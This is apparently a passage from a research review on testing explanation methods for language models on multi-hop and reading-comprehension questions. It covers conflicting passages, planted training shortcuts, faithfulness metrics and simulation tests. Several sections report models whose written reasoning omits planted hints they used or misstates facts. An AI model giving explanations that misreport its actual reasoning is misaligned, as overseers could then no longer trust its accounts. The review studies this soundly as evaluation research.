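Other researchers look for the mechanism inside the model that produces citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) runs Llama-3.1-8B twice on each question, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one of matching form, and compares the activity of the model's components. Abbas and colleagues also mention that van Dort and Heuss found that, in one model of this size, shallow heuristics choose the citation in parallel with the generation of the answer. If this is common, a citation could point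 to the right passage without showing how the model used it.

Replacing the final value also tests only the last hop. If the evaluator changes the Kalahari's area to 700,000 km², a model that starts from Ghanzi and a model that looks for any desert with a stated area will both report the new figure. To test the first hop, the evaluator would have to change the text to place Ghanzi in another desert whose area is also given.

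## Testing explanation methods where the evidence used is known

Changing a value in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did, can show whether an answer came from the text or from memory. An evaluator can use the same idea to test explanation methods by arranging the input so that the answer shows which text the model relied on, then checking whether the explanation highlights that text. Unlike a deletion test, this doesn't depend on how the model reacts to damaged text.

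### Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built a test of this kind for word attributions. They first ask the model a question without any text and record its answer. They then supply passages that give a different one. For example, one question asks where the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model's answer from memory is "Newport". There are four arrangements:

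- One conflicting passage, which places the club's headquarters in Ankara.
- One irrelevant passage, which places the headquarters of World Wrestling Entertainment in Santiago.
- Two conflicting passages, one naming Ankara and the other Calgary.
- The irrelevant passage followed by the conflicting one.

They also test both two-passage arrangements with the passages in reverse order. The irrelevant passage works much like Jia and Liang's added sentences, since it answers the same kind of question about something else.

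Sun and colleagues then sort the cases by the model's answer. An answer of "Ankara" came from the passage, because the model gave a different answer without it. They count an answer of "Newport" as coming from memory. When two passages conflict, an answer of "Ankara" or "Calgary" indicates which one the model used.

The memory label is the less certain of these. The published Ankara passage also describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales", and the club's name contains "Newport", so a model could have copied the word from the text. Sun and colleagues say they dropped passages that reveal the remembered answer, but they evidently missed this one.

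### Scoring the highlights

The first measure compares the ranks of highlighted words. Suppose that the model receives both conflicting passages and answers "Ankara", which is in the first. Two explanation methods return these five top words (the rankings are invented):

| Rank | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ankara (first passage) | Calgary (second) |
| 2 | headquarters (first) | football (second) |
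| 3 | Calgary (second) | Ankara (first) |
| 4 | Turkey (first) | club (second) |
| 5 | based (second) | Turkey (first) |

For Method X, the average rank is (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.33 for words from the first passage and (3 + 5)/2 = 4 for words from the second. The margin is the unused passage's average minus the used passage's, here 4 − 2.33 = 1.67. A positive margin means the method ranked words from the used passage higher on average. For Method Y, the two averages are swapped, so the margin is −1.67.

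Because a single passage can't be compared with others, the evaluator checks whether its words rank higher when the model copied its answer from the passage than when it answered from memory.

The second measure is how well the importance scores predict the source of the answer. It uses only the five highest scores in each passage, without the words they belong to. If Y is the source and X is the set of scores, the measure is I(Y; X)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the initial uncertainty about the source and I(Y; X) is how much of it the scores remove. Sun and colleagues call this simulatability, although the test doesn't involve anyone reading the explanation.

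The third measure is the reciprocal rank of the answer word, averaged over all cases. Method X ranks "Ankara" first and scores 1, while Method Y ranks it third and scores 1/3. Method Y therefore gets a respectable score even though it points mainly to the wrong passage.

### Results for four methods

Sun and colleagues tested four ways of scoring words:

- Feature ablation replaces one word at a time with padding and measures the effect on the answer.
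- Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from an input of pure padding to the real one.
- The attention method uses an attention head, a component that determines how much the network draws on each earlier word. It takes the most influential head in the last layer and displays its weights.
- MechLight, their own method, searches every layer for the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, then displays that head's weights.

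They ran these on five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and on questions from four datasets. The table summarises the results, with higher numbers better throughout:

| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed, one conflicting passage | Same, two passages | Reciprocal rank of the answer word, one conflicting passage | Same, two conflicting passages |
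|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | Highly variable |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | Little | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention | About 9% | Little | 0.147 | 0.162 |

MechLight did best overall, but even its scores left most of the uncertainty about the source unresolved. It also had the advantage of using the rival answer as well as the model's own. Someone using it to explain an ordinary answer would first have to find a plausible rival.

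Small differences in the uncertainty columns probably mean little. The paper's appendix estimates the remaining uncertainty from the sources of each case's five most similar cases, and among only five cases, one source is often overrepresented by chance. With two equally common sources, that formula would show about a 17% reduction in uncertainty even if the scores were completely uninformative. Two of the published figures are lower than this, so they may come from another calculation. A second version of the measure, which predicts each new case from earlier ones, avoids this bias and showed similar trends.

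Integrated gradients came a close second to MechLight at finding the answer word in a single passage, but its scores were little help in telling whether the model had used the passage at all. Sun and colleagues conclude that it has no value for showing how a model uses context. That is too strong given how well it found the answer word, but it would be a poor choice for telling whether a model answered from memory or from the passage.

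A method that ranked the answer first a third of the time and far down the list otherwise would have a reciprocal rank of about 0.345, so that score doesn't mean the answer was typically third. Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset and found highlights on punctuation, words like "the", names next to the answer, and question words such as "who".

### Longer passages and the order of passages

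All four methods did worse on longer text. Two of the datasets, World Capital and Counterfact, supply a single short sentence such as "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta". The other two, Fakepedia and ConflictQA, supply passages averaging roughly 600 to 700 in length. The unit appears to be characters, since the Valletta sentence has 38 and the World Capital average is 37.9. Each longer passage is then about a paragraph, and even two of them are much shorter than HotpotQA's ten paragraphs. Yet on ConflictQA every method did poorly at placing the answer among its top ten words.

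With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients also tended to favour the second, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the first, even when the answer came from the other passage. These position biases remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so they did not depend on the content.

Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models or the methods cause the biases. Since the same models produced opposite biases with different methods, the methods must be at least partly responsible. Anyone using these methods on several passages should repeat the explanation with the passages in another order and check that the answer stays the same.

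Deletion scores would not have revealed these problems. With Qwen2.5-7B on single Fakepedia passages, attention had the highest comprehensiveness, a deletion score, of the four methods, and MechLight had the lowest. An evaluator relying on this score would have picked the method worst at finding the answer word. With Pythia-6.9B, attention had the lowest comprehensiveness, so the score did not rank the methods consistently across models.

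### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Another way to know what a model relies on is to teach it a shortcut. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with models that classify text, for example as positive or negative film reviews:

1. Choose a shortcut. In the simplest case, an artificial word "#0" marks a text as negative and "#1" marks it as positive.
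2. Insert these words into copies of real examples and set the labels to match. The copies enlarge the dataset by 20%.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should be almost always right and the second should be right half the time, which shows that nothing else in the texts gives the label away.
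5. Check whether each explanation method ranks the planted words highest.

The models passed the fourth step. Those trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% of the new texts right, and those trained without it got 50%.

Bastings and colleagues also planted shortcuts that depend on two words. In one, "#0" and "#1" indicate the label only when a third special word is present. The table gives precision on short film reviews, meaning the share of the top places (one or two, depending on the shortcut) that planted words filled. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word:

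| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients from padding | 0.79 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients from a blank or unknown word | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

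No method was best for both models. A method could score perfectly on the one-word shortcut and much worse on the harder one. On the LSTM, the score for multiplying the gradient by the input fell from 1.00 on the one-word shortcut to 0.76 on the harder one with short reviews, and to 0.35 with reviews about ten times as long. Methods that pass simple tests may therefore still be unreliable for multi-hop questions, where one piece of evidence often matters only in combination with another.

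Sun and colleagues' result counts against only one version of one gradient method, integrated gradients started from padding. In these tests, starting from padding was much worse than starting from a blank marker for BERT's two-word shortcut. The best method for BERT was the plain size of the gradient, which Sun and colleagues did not test.

However, a planted word is unusually easy to find. The shortcut in the Ghanzi example is a rule rather than a word, and Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that highlighting does not reveal a model's logic or how parts of the input interact.

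### Testing the faithfulness scores themselves

Researchers have also used known cases to test scores meant to measure faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this for written explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They put a false fact in the model's prompt, for instance that Rihanna is a researcher, and asked whether she is a singer. The model should answer "no", and a faithful explanation would be that she is a researcher. An explanation that she is a lawyer supports the same answer but cites a fact that was not in the prompt. A good faithfulness score should rate the first explanation higher. Ties count as half correct, so random scores would be right 50% of the time.

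One of their four tasks consists of 200 multi-hop questions, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Baldwin has three children in one version and four in the other, while Eastwood has seven in both. The answer is always "no", and the two explanations differ in a single number.

The best of the six scores, called filler tokens, replaces the explanation with dots and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer drops. On questions like the Rihanna one, it was right 83% of the time with one model and 89% with the other. On the multi-hop questions, its accuracy fell to 68% and 59%, but it was the only score to beat chance with both models.

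Even in these tests, the correct verdict is partly an assumption. Zaman and Srivastava used prepared explanations in the main experiment, and the one labeled faithful is faithful only if the model adopted the false fact. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other. On a task about capital cities, it did so less than half the time, so they call those results unreliable. The filler-token score may also reflect consistency with the prompt, since the unfaithful explanation contradicts a fact stated there.

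In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed tasks where the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. This let them label the faithfulness of 3,066 pieces of written reasoning from ten models. Most faithfulness metrics were close to chance at identifying unfaithful reasoning. The best AUROC was 0.70 for a whole piece of reasoning and 0.59 for a single step (chance is 0.5).

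Automatic faithfulness scores may be least reliable when the model's answer is wrong, which is when explanations matter most. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay and Aryal, 2026) compared such scores with human labels of faithfulness. The scores reached 0.63 to 0.67 when the answer was right, but none was detectably better than chance when it was wrong. A common score based on removing reasoning steps even tended to rate unfaithful explanations higher than faithful ones. Human labels are a doubtful standard for faithfulness, but the same reversal occurred when experiments established that an answer depended on a planted hint.

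If a model uses a planted hint but doesn't mention it in its explanation, the explanation may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, therefore warn against relying on hint-based tests alone.

### From one known passage to several hops

Each of Sun and colleagues' cases has one main source and a short answer that appears in the passage. Many multi-hop questions have neither. A yes/no question has no answer word to rank, and a bridge question should draw on two passages, only one of which contains the answer.

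Sun and colleagues suggest extending their measures by comparing the supporting passages, as a group, with the unused ones, and by counting how many of the supporting passages an explanation finds. They add that both extensions require identifying the supporting passages first. HotpotQA's annotations can't identify them, because a model may have skipped a hop and answered without using every annotated passage.

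The evaluator could instead test whether the model uses both hops by giving two deserts invented areas and moving Ghanzi from the first desert to the second. If the model's answer changes to the second desert's area, the model must have used both the sentence about Ghanzi and the sentence containing the answer. A good attribution method should give both sentences high scores.

This would show which sentences the model used, but not what it did with them. One model might find which desert Ghanzi is in and then look up its area. Another might consider every desert with a stated area and rule out those that don't contain the town. Both would pass the test with the same two sentences highlighted.

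## Predicting the model's behaviour on altered passages

In the HotpotQA question about two documentaries, Ye and colleagues' model kept answering "yes" even when "documentary" became "romance". The two word-level methods, integrated gradients and DiffMask, had wrongly suggested that the genres mattered. Ye and colleagues' own method, which scores pairs of words, put most of the weight on links with the question and little on links involving "documentary". Most people would find this the least convincing of the three explanations, but it was the only one that suggested changing the genre would make no difference.

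One example can't show which method is better, so Ye and colleagues repeated the exercise on 376 questions of three kinds.

### From a hypothesis to a score

For each question, they did the following:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as that it compares the two films' genres.
2. Write realistic alterations of the passage that should reveal whether the hypothesis is true. The original and its alterations form a set.
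3. Run the model on the whole set and record a single label, 1 if the hypothesis held and 0 if it did not.
4. Explain the model's answer to the original passage only, and reduce the explanation to one number, f. Here f is the total score of the two occurrences of "documentary".
5. Predict the label from f. If f is above a threshold, predict that the answer will change when the genres do.

Ye and colleagues report simulation accuracy and AUC for each method. Simulation accuracy is the share of labels predicted correctly with the best possible threshold. AUC, called AUROC earlier, measures how well f separates the two labels without using a threshold, and an AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

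The label is cruder than the hypothesis because it records only whether the altered words affected the model's answer. In the yes/no sets, it is 1 if any alteration changes the answer, even if the new answer is wrong. A model that answered "no" whenever the word "romance" appeared would get a 1 without comparing anything.

### Methods that score single words

LIME and integrated gradients work as in the earlier tests. Like LIME, SHAP fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the text and scores each word by its coefficient in the formula. LIME uses a rule of thumb to decide how much each copy counts, while SHAP weights the copies so that the scores estimate Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that word, taken over every possible order of adding the words.

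DiffMask is by De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*. They wanted to avoid a flaw in methods that search for the smallest sufficient part of an input. Suppose a model decides whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search can delete everything except a single 8 and still get the same answer, although the model had to count both digits. DiffMask instead trains a small second network to predict which words the model can do without:

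- The second network reads the model's internal representations up to a chosen layer and decides whether to keep or mask each word.
- A learned blank vector replaces the masked words, and the model runs again.
- Training rewards the second network for masking as many words as possible while the model's output stays close to the original.

A word's score is the probability that the second network keeps it. The choice of layer also roughly indicates when a word can be dropped. One SQuAD question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage also names their hotel. In a 24-layer model, the second network could discard the hotel only after 13 to 16 layers.

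### Methods that score pairs of words

Archipelago, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, scores a group of words by blanking out everything else. If I is the group, its score is

φ(I) = f(only the words in I) − f(blank input)

where f is now the model's output. To find words that belong together, the method checks whether the effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects. Tsang and colleagues give the example of "not very bad", where isolating "very bad" reveals that these two words are negative even though the whole phrase is not. They call this the island effect. It makes sense for judging sentiment, but as Ye and colleagues point out, it can leave a reading-comprehension model with nonsense. An input that consists of "both", "documentary" and a page of blanks doesn't contain a question.

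Attention attribution, by Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, keeps the text intact and alters the network's attention weights. The weight for words i and j says how much the network draws on word j when it updates its representation of word i. A large weight need not matter to the output. In BERT, for example, the marker that separates two sentences received large weights but contributed little. The method therefore multiplies each weight by the model's sensitivity to it:

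Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

Here A contains the attention weights, F is the model's output, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. As α rises from 0 to 1, the weights grow from zero to their actual values. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging the sensitivity over 20 steps. Summing the results over all layers and attention heads gives one score for each pair of words.

Ye and colleagues object to scaling every layer at once. The weights in later layers normally depend on what earlier layers have computed, so forcing them all to grow together could distort the scores of the earlier links. Their layer-wise version scales one layer at a time:

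Attr(Aᵢ) = Aᵢ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ(αAᵢ)/∂Aᵢ dα

Fᵢ is the output when only layer i is scaled and the network computes the other layers as usual.

In a simplified example, a fact has to pass through two links in successive layers, each with a weight of 0.8, and the output is their product, 0.64. The original method scales both links together and splits the credit between them, giving each a score of 0.8 × ∫₀¹ 0.8α dα = 0.32. The layer-wise version scales them separately and gives each full credit, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This could help with multi-hop questions, where information may have to travel through several layers, but the scores no longer add up to the output.

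### Three kinds of question

The first test used yes/no questions from HotpotQA such as "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passage describes Walter as German and Eyharts as French. Using either word for either man gives four versions of the passage, and the correct answer depends on the version. Ye and colleagues looked through 61 questions to find 50 that they could alter like this. They skipped questions such as one about whether two places are coastal cities, because the text never states this directly. As with the documentaries, f is the total score of the altered words. For a pairwise method, it is the total score of all pairs that include one of those words. The model changed its answer in 26 of the 50 sets of versions.

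The second test used 50 bridge questions. One asks what government position a woman held, with a clause that identifies her by a film role. Ye and colleagues call the part without the clause the primary question. Their layer-wise method found the strongest link between "what government position" and "United States Ambassador" in the passage, which suggested that the model was ignoring the clause. When they added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, the model's answer changed to "United States secretary".

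Two researchers each wrote one such sentence for every question. Here f is the share of the question's total score that falls on the primary question, so a high f predicts that the model will be fooled. The labels are also reversed, because the hypothesis is that the model reasons correctly and will keep its answer. At least one added sentence changed the answer in 28 sets.

The third test reused the misleading AddSent sentences for SQuAD, on 276 questions with at least four valid sentences each. The label is 1 if none of them misled the model. This time f is the score of the question's proper nouns and numbers. For a question about which Florida stadium was considered for Super Bowl 50, these are "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50". A model that uses them should not be misled by a sentence about another place or game.

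The table gives simulation accuracy, with AUC in brackets, both in percent. The first two rows are baselines that use no explanation. One always predicts the more common label, and the other uses the model's confidence in its original answer as f.

| Method | Yes/no, 50 sets | Bridge, 50 sets | Adversarial SQuAD, 276 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common label | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 (49.8) | 66.0 (65.9) | 58.3 (57.8) |
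| LIME | 72.0 (73.6) | 74.0 (71.4) | 67.7 (68.3) |
| SHAP | 72.0 (70.5) | 76.0 (75.0) | 65.9 (68.3) |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 (75.2) | 72.0 (77.9) | 61.6 (61.1) |
| DiffMask | 66.0 (60.2) | 68.0 (62.3) | 57.6 (53.6) |
| Archipelago | 56.0 (53.2) | 62.0 (57.5) | 58.6 (56.2) |
| Attention attribution | 66.0 (63.6) | 72.0 (79.1) | 69.4 (72.5) |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84.0 (87.9) | 78.0 (81.7) | 70.0 (72.1) |

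### How much the differences mean

Ye and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise accuracy on the same sets they used to score it. This inflates every method's accuracy, especially with only 50 sets. If f were a random number, choosing the best threshold in this way would give an average accuracy of about 58% on the yes/no questions, 60% on the bridge questions and 54% on adversarial SQuAD. Archipelago's 56% on yes/no questions is therefore no better than random numbers. The model's confidence gave 64% accuracy on the same questions although its AUC was 49.8%, so its apparent advantage over the 52% baseline probably comes from the choice of threshold.

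The layer-wise method's 84% is far too high to explain in this way. It leads the best word-level methods by 12 points, or six sets, and its AUC is also well ahead. On bridge questions, it leads SHAP by two points, or one set, and the difference is not statistically significant. On adversarial SQuAD, it leads LIME by about six sets out of 276.

The paper says its significance tests compared accuracy, but it marks the lead over LIME on bridge questions as significant even though the accuracy lead is only two sets. The marks are next to the AUC figures and probably refer to those.

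The study also has no separate set of questions for confirming the result. Ye and colleagues proposed and tested the layer-wise method in the same paper, so its advantage on yes/no questions needs to be replicated on new data and other models.

### Do pairs suit reading comprehension better?

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, one pairwise method, layer-wise attention attribution, predicted the model's behaviour well, but the results don't support their broader conclusion that pairwise attributions suit reading comprehension better than word-level ones. Archipelago, another pairwise method, came last among the explanation methods on both kinds of HotpotQA question. The original attention attribution, also pairwise, did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on yes/no questions.

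Even that success may owe little to the pairwise scores. To calculate f, Ye and colleagues added up every pair that included an altered word, whatever the other word was, so a link between the two occurrences of "documentary" counted the same as a link between "documentary" and a comma. This turns the pairwise scores back into a score for each word, or group of words, before any prediction. The layer-wise method may just measure the importance of words more accurately. One could test whether pairs help by checking this total against a rule that uses only the links a comparison would need, such as those between the two genres and the word "both".

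Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, provide more direct evidence that combinations of sentences matter. They masked whole sentences of a HotpotQA context in many patterns and recorded how readily Llama-3.2-3B still produced its original answer. They then fitted a formula to these results that includes terms for combinations of sentences. On contexts too long for earlier methods of finding combinations, it predicted the effect of new random masks better than formulas that score each sentence separately. In one context of 128 sentences, the highest-scoring combination of three was the three sentences that annotators had marked.

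This test uses the combinations themselves to predict the model's behaviour. But it alters passages by deletion, which Ye and colleagues rejected as unrealistic, so it is unclear whether such scores would also predict the effect of changing a fact.

### What the hand-made rules contribute

None of these methods produces a prediction by itself. LIME returns a list of scores, and Ye and colleagues chose which words' scores to add up and decided that a high total for "documentary" means the answer will change. The test therefore measures how well a method works for someone who already has a good hypothesis and knows which words to check. A person with only a heat map would have to find those words among hundreds.

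A poor result can also come from the rule. DiffMask identifies which words the model needs, so it gives high scores to many of them, and adding those scores up doesn't separate important words from merely useful ones. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that another rule might make better use of DiffMask's scores. For bridge questions, f is a share of the total, which cancels out differences between questions in the overall size of the scores. For yes/no questions, f is a plain sum, so a method whose scores happen to be larger for some passages is at a disadvantage.

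The predictions are also coarse. They cover whether any alteration in the set will change the answer, but not which alteration will change it or what the new answer will be.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, removed the hand-made rule and let a language model interpret the attributions. They built 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a version of the dataset that includes questions the passage cannot answer. Both questions in a pair concern the same passage, so it is the question that changes. GPT-5-mini saw the passage, the first question and the answer that a smaller model had given, and had to predict that model's answer to the second question. It did this once without an explanation and once with the highest-scoring word or sentence from an attribution method, put into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table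 shows the change in exact match, in percentage points:

| Model explained | Top word | Top sentence | Top sentence and word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.3 | +16.9 | +8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.1 | +9.9 | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.6 | +14.7 | +8.8 |

Word-level attributions added almost nothing, and adding words to a sentence made it a less useful explanation. This suggests that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients reached 72% on yes/no questions in large part because Ye and colleagues knew which words to check. The comparison is loose because the models, questions and attribution methods all differed.

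The benefit of sentences may also depend on how one measures it. GPT-5-mini already had the whole passage, so the sentence gave it no new facts. When Hong and Roth instead trained a small model to imitate the larger one's answers, with or without its explanations, the gains from attributions did not reliably carry over. (They also tested explanations that the models wrote themselves.)

### Why no method revealed the effect of paragraph order

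None of the methods could have predicted that Ye and colleagues' model would often change its answer when they shuffled the paragraphs, because none of them scores position.

A network like RoBERTa combines each word with a code for its position in the text. LIME and SHAP remove words but keep the remaining ones in order, and the attention methods strengthen or weaken links between words without moving them. A high score for the answer word could therefore reflect its meaning, its position or both. An evaluator has to move the text and run the model again to test for an effect of position.

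The same goes for any influence that the explanation format cannot represent. Ye and colleagues recommend first deciding which alterations and behaviours matter, then developing explanations that can predict those behaviours.

### Comparing the model with the steps a reader should take

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, take their hypotheses from the steps that a competent reader would follow. Take the question of which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*:

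1. Interpret the question. It asks for the film with the earlier release date.
2. Find the relevant information by matching the names in the question to the same names in the text. The dates are 2003 and 1932.
3. Carry out the operation. 1932 is earlier than 2003, so the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.

In other questions, the last step is coreference resolution, working out whom or what a word like "he" refers to. Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue that a model is as competent as a person only if it answers correctly, relies mainly on information that a competent reader would find relevant, and still does both in new situations that such a reader could handle easily.

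They tested the last step, since it depends on the first and most names in the question match the text exactly. For comparison questions, they replaced the comparing word with its opposite, such as "earlier" with "later", which should reverse the answer. For coreference, they rewrote 100 passages by hand. In one, the composer Górecki says he had an aunt in Auschwitz. In the altered version, the aunt belongs to an invented nephew, Mike Wazowski.

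The change barely affected the largest model, a version of RoBERTa, on comparison questions, where its F1 went from 99.4 to 98.9. On coreference questions its F1 fell from 92.0 to 70.7, and the scores of four smaller BERT models fell further. The models had evidently not learned to follow a reference reliably, but a failed test can rule out the expected steps without identifying the shortcut used instead. One simple strategy, taking a name of the right type from the most similar sentence, scored only 21.5 F1 on coreference questions, while even the smallest model scored 50.9.

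Ray Choudhury and colleagues then used opposites that never occurred in the comparison training questions, such as "more junior" for "older". RoBERTa's F1 fell to 77.2, and they conclude that the models had learned particular words instead of a general ability to compare. But some of the drop may come from the alterations themselves. Their list replaces "first" with "less recently", but the film that came out less recently is the one that came out first. If they expected the opposite answer, a model that understood the question would have lost marks.

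Their comparison with attributions is the most useful part for judging explanations. They took the comparison questions and checked whether the comparing word had a significantly higher average score than other words in the question, leaving out verbs and the things compared. They define the resulting alignment score as a share of all questions, and require correct answers to both versions. But the smallest model's 86.3% is higher than its F1 of 45.3 on the altered questions, so they must have counted only the questions that a model got right both times. Occlusion, in the table, means replacing one word at a time with a blank marker. All figures except F1 are in percent:

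| Model | F1, original | F1, altered | Alignment, integrated gradients | Alignment, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 33.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 82.2 | 42.0 |
| BERT small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 86.3 | 16.3 |

According to integrated gradients, the small models rely on the comparing word more consistently than the large ones, but according to occlusion they rely on it less. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may be unreliable, or that the small models may rely too heavily on a few familiar words. The smallest model got 87% of the original questions with "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right, but only 28% of the others.

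The first explanation seems more likely for the large models. Each scored pair of questions differs only in the comparing expression, and the model answered both correctly, so that expression must have affected the answer. Yet integrated gradients failed to single it out in about two thirds of cases. This isn't conclusive, because other words in the question could have mattered more. The test is also demanding, since the comparing expression is often a single word, which gives a significance test little data.

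The coreference results add little to this. The smallest model's alignment scores there, 83.3% and 33.3%, are both multiples of one sixth, so they could come from as few as six questions.

### Building a set of altered passages now

Ye and colleagues' method is still a good basis for a new test, but current language models require some changes.

The first is to use invented names and facts, as Tao and colleagues did when they rebuilt MuSiQue questions. Otherwise a model might keep answering "yes" after the edit because it remembers the real films as documentaries, not because it fails to compare genres.

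A language model can draft the alterations, as GPT-4 did for Bhuiya and colleagues, but people should check at least a sample to confirm that the text is consistent and that the correct answer changes, or stays the same, as intended. Hand-written sets need the same check. One of Ye and colleagues' bridge questions asks about the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel. The answer depends on Kasper being Peter Schmeichel's son, but the published passage calls him the son of Manuel Neuer, so a careful reader can't follow the intended link.

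The labels also need more than one run, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, have a suitable rule. They wanted to know whether a model's answer depended on a piece of information supplied with the question, such as a retrieved passage that supports a particular answer. If the model gave that answer, they removed the piece and asked the question four more times:

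- If the same answer came back at most once, they counted the information as influential.
- If it came back three or four times, they counted it as not influential.
- If it came back twice, they left the case out of the scoring.

An evaluator could treat an altered passage the same way and exclude sets where the answer changes about half the time. The share of excluded sets is worth reporting, since excluding many would make the model look more predictable than it is.

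The threshold should be chosen on questions that aren't used for scoring. Zhou and colleagues made their design choices on one set of questions, scored a second set once and then drew a third to repeat the result. They report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on influential cases and accuracy on the rest. Always making the same prediction gives 50%, however common one label is. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions. Resampling this way also matters for altered passages, because several versions of one question are not independent evidence.

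Baselines should include the most obvious guess an observer could make without an explanation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with user suggestions, an observer could simply guess that the suggestion influenced the answer whenever the two agreed. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, mainly because models rarely gave a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion had influenced them. An explanation method that scored 0.80 on those questions might therefore have given the observer no new information. To avoid this problem, evaluations can report results separately for cases where the obvious guess doesn't help.

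Finally, 50 sets are too few to rank similar methods. If two methods disagree on one set in five, it takes about 150 sets to have an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point difference in accuracy, and about 3,900 to detect the two-point difference between the layer-wise method and SHAP on bridge questions.

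## Evaluating explanations that the model writes itself

Readers can use a written explanation to predict a model's behavior without a hand-made rule. An attribution method gives "documentary" a high score, whereas a model can write that it compared the genres of the two films. Any reader can then work out what should happen if one genre changes. But the model can write this whether or not it compared anything. It can also misreport the passage or argue for an answer other than the one it gives. These last two faults are easier to study because a careful reader can find them in the text.

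### Factuality and consistency on adversarial HotpotQA

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, examined explanations written by InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They used 250 HotpotQA questions, balanced between those the model got right and those it got wrong. Each question came with its two supporting paragraphs and two of Jiang and Bansal's misleading ones. The prompt included six worked examples with explanations. The model gave its explanation before the answer in one condition and after it in the other.

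Ye and Durrett judged each explanation by hand for factuality, meaning that it agrees with the supplied passage, and for consistency, meaning that a human reader would draw the model's answer from it. One question asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. The passage gives 24 volumes for that series, *Seito Shokun!*, while a misleading paragraph gives 64 for an invented title. InstructGPT named the right series but wrote that it has 64 chapters and answered "64", so its explanation was consistent but not factual. On another question, its explanation was factual but inconsistent, because it correctly gave 1835 as George Atzerodt's year of birth and 1808 as Andrew Johnson's, but the model then named Atzerodt as the older man.

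When InstructGPT explained before answering, 62.0% of its answers were correct, 79.6% of its explanations were factual and 91.2% were consistent. When it answered first, the figures were 54.0%, 69.2% and 82.0%. In both conditions, its explanations more often relied on false premises than failed to support its answer, and false premises are harder for a reader to notice without checking the passage.

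With explanations first, factuality matched correctness in 80.0% of cases, meaning that the explanation was factual and the answer right, or neither. The published percentages are enough to work out the underlying counts:

| Explanation | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 152 | 47 |
| Not factual | 3 | 48 |
| Consistent | 152 | 76 |
| Inconsistent | 3 | 19 |

A nonfactual explanation was a strong sign that the answer was wrong, since 48 of 51 such explanations came with wrong answers. A factual explanation was much weaker evidence that the answer was right, and a consistent one was weaker still, because 76 of the 95 wrong answers had consistent explanations.

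Ye and Durrett used this pattern to adjust the model's confidence in its answers. As a rough substitute for checking facts, they took each sentence of the explanation and found the paragraph that contained the largest fraction of its words. The explanation's score was the lowest of these fractions. A linear model then computed the new confidence from this score and the answer's probability.

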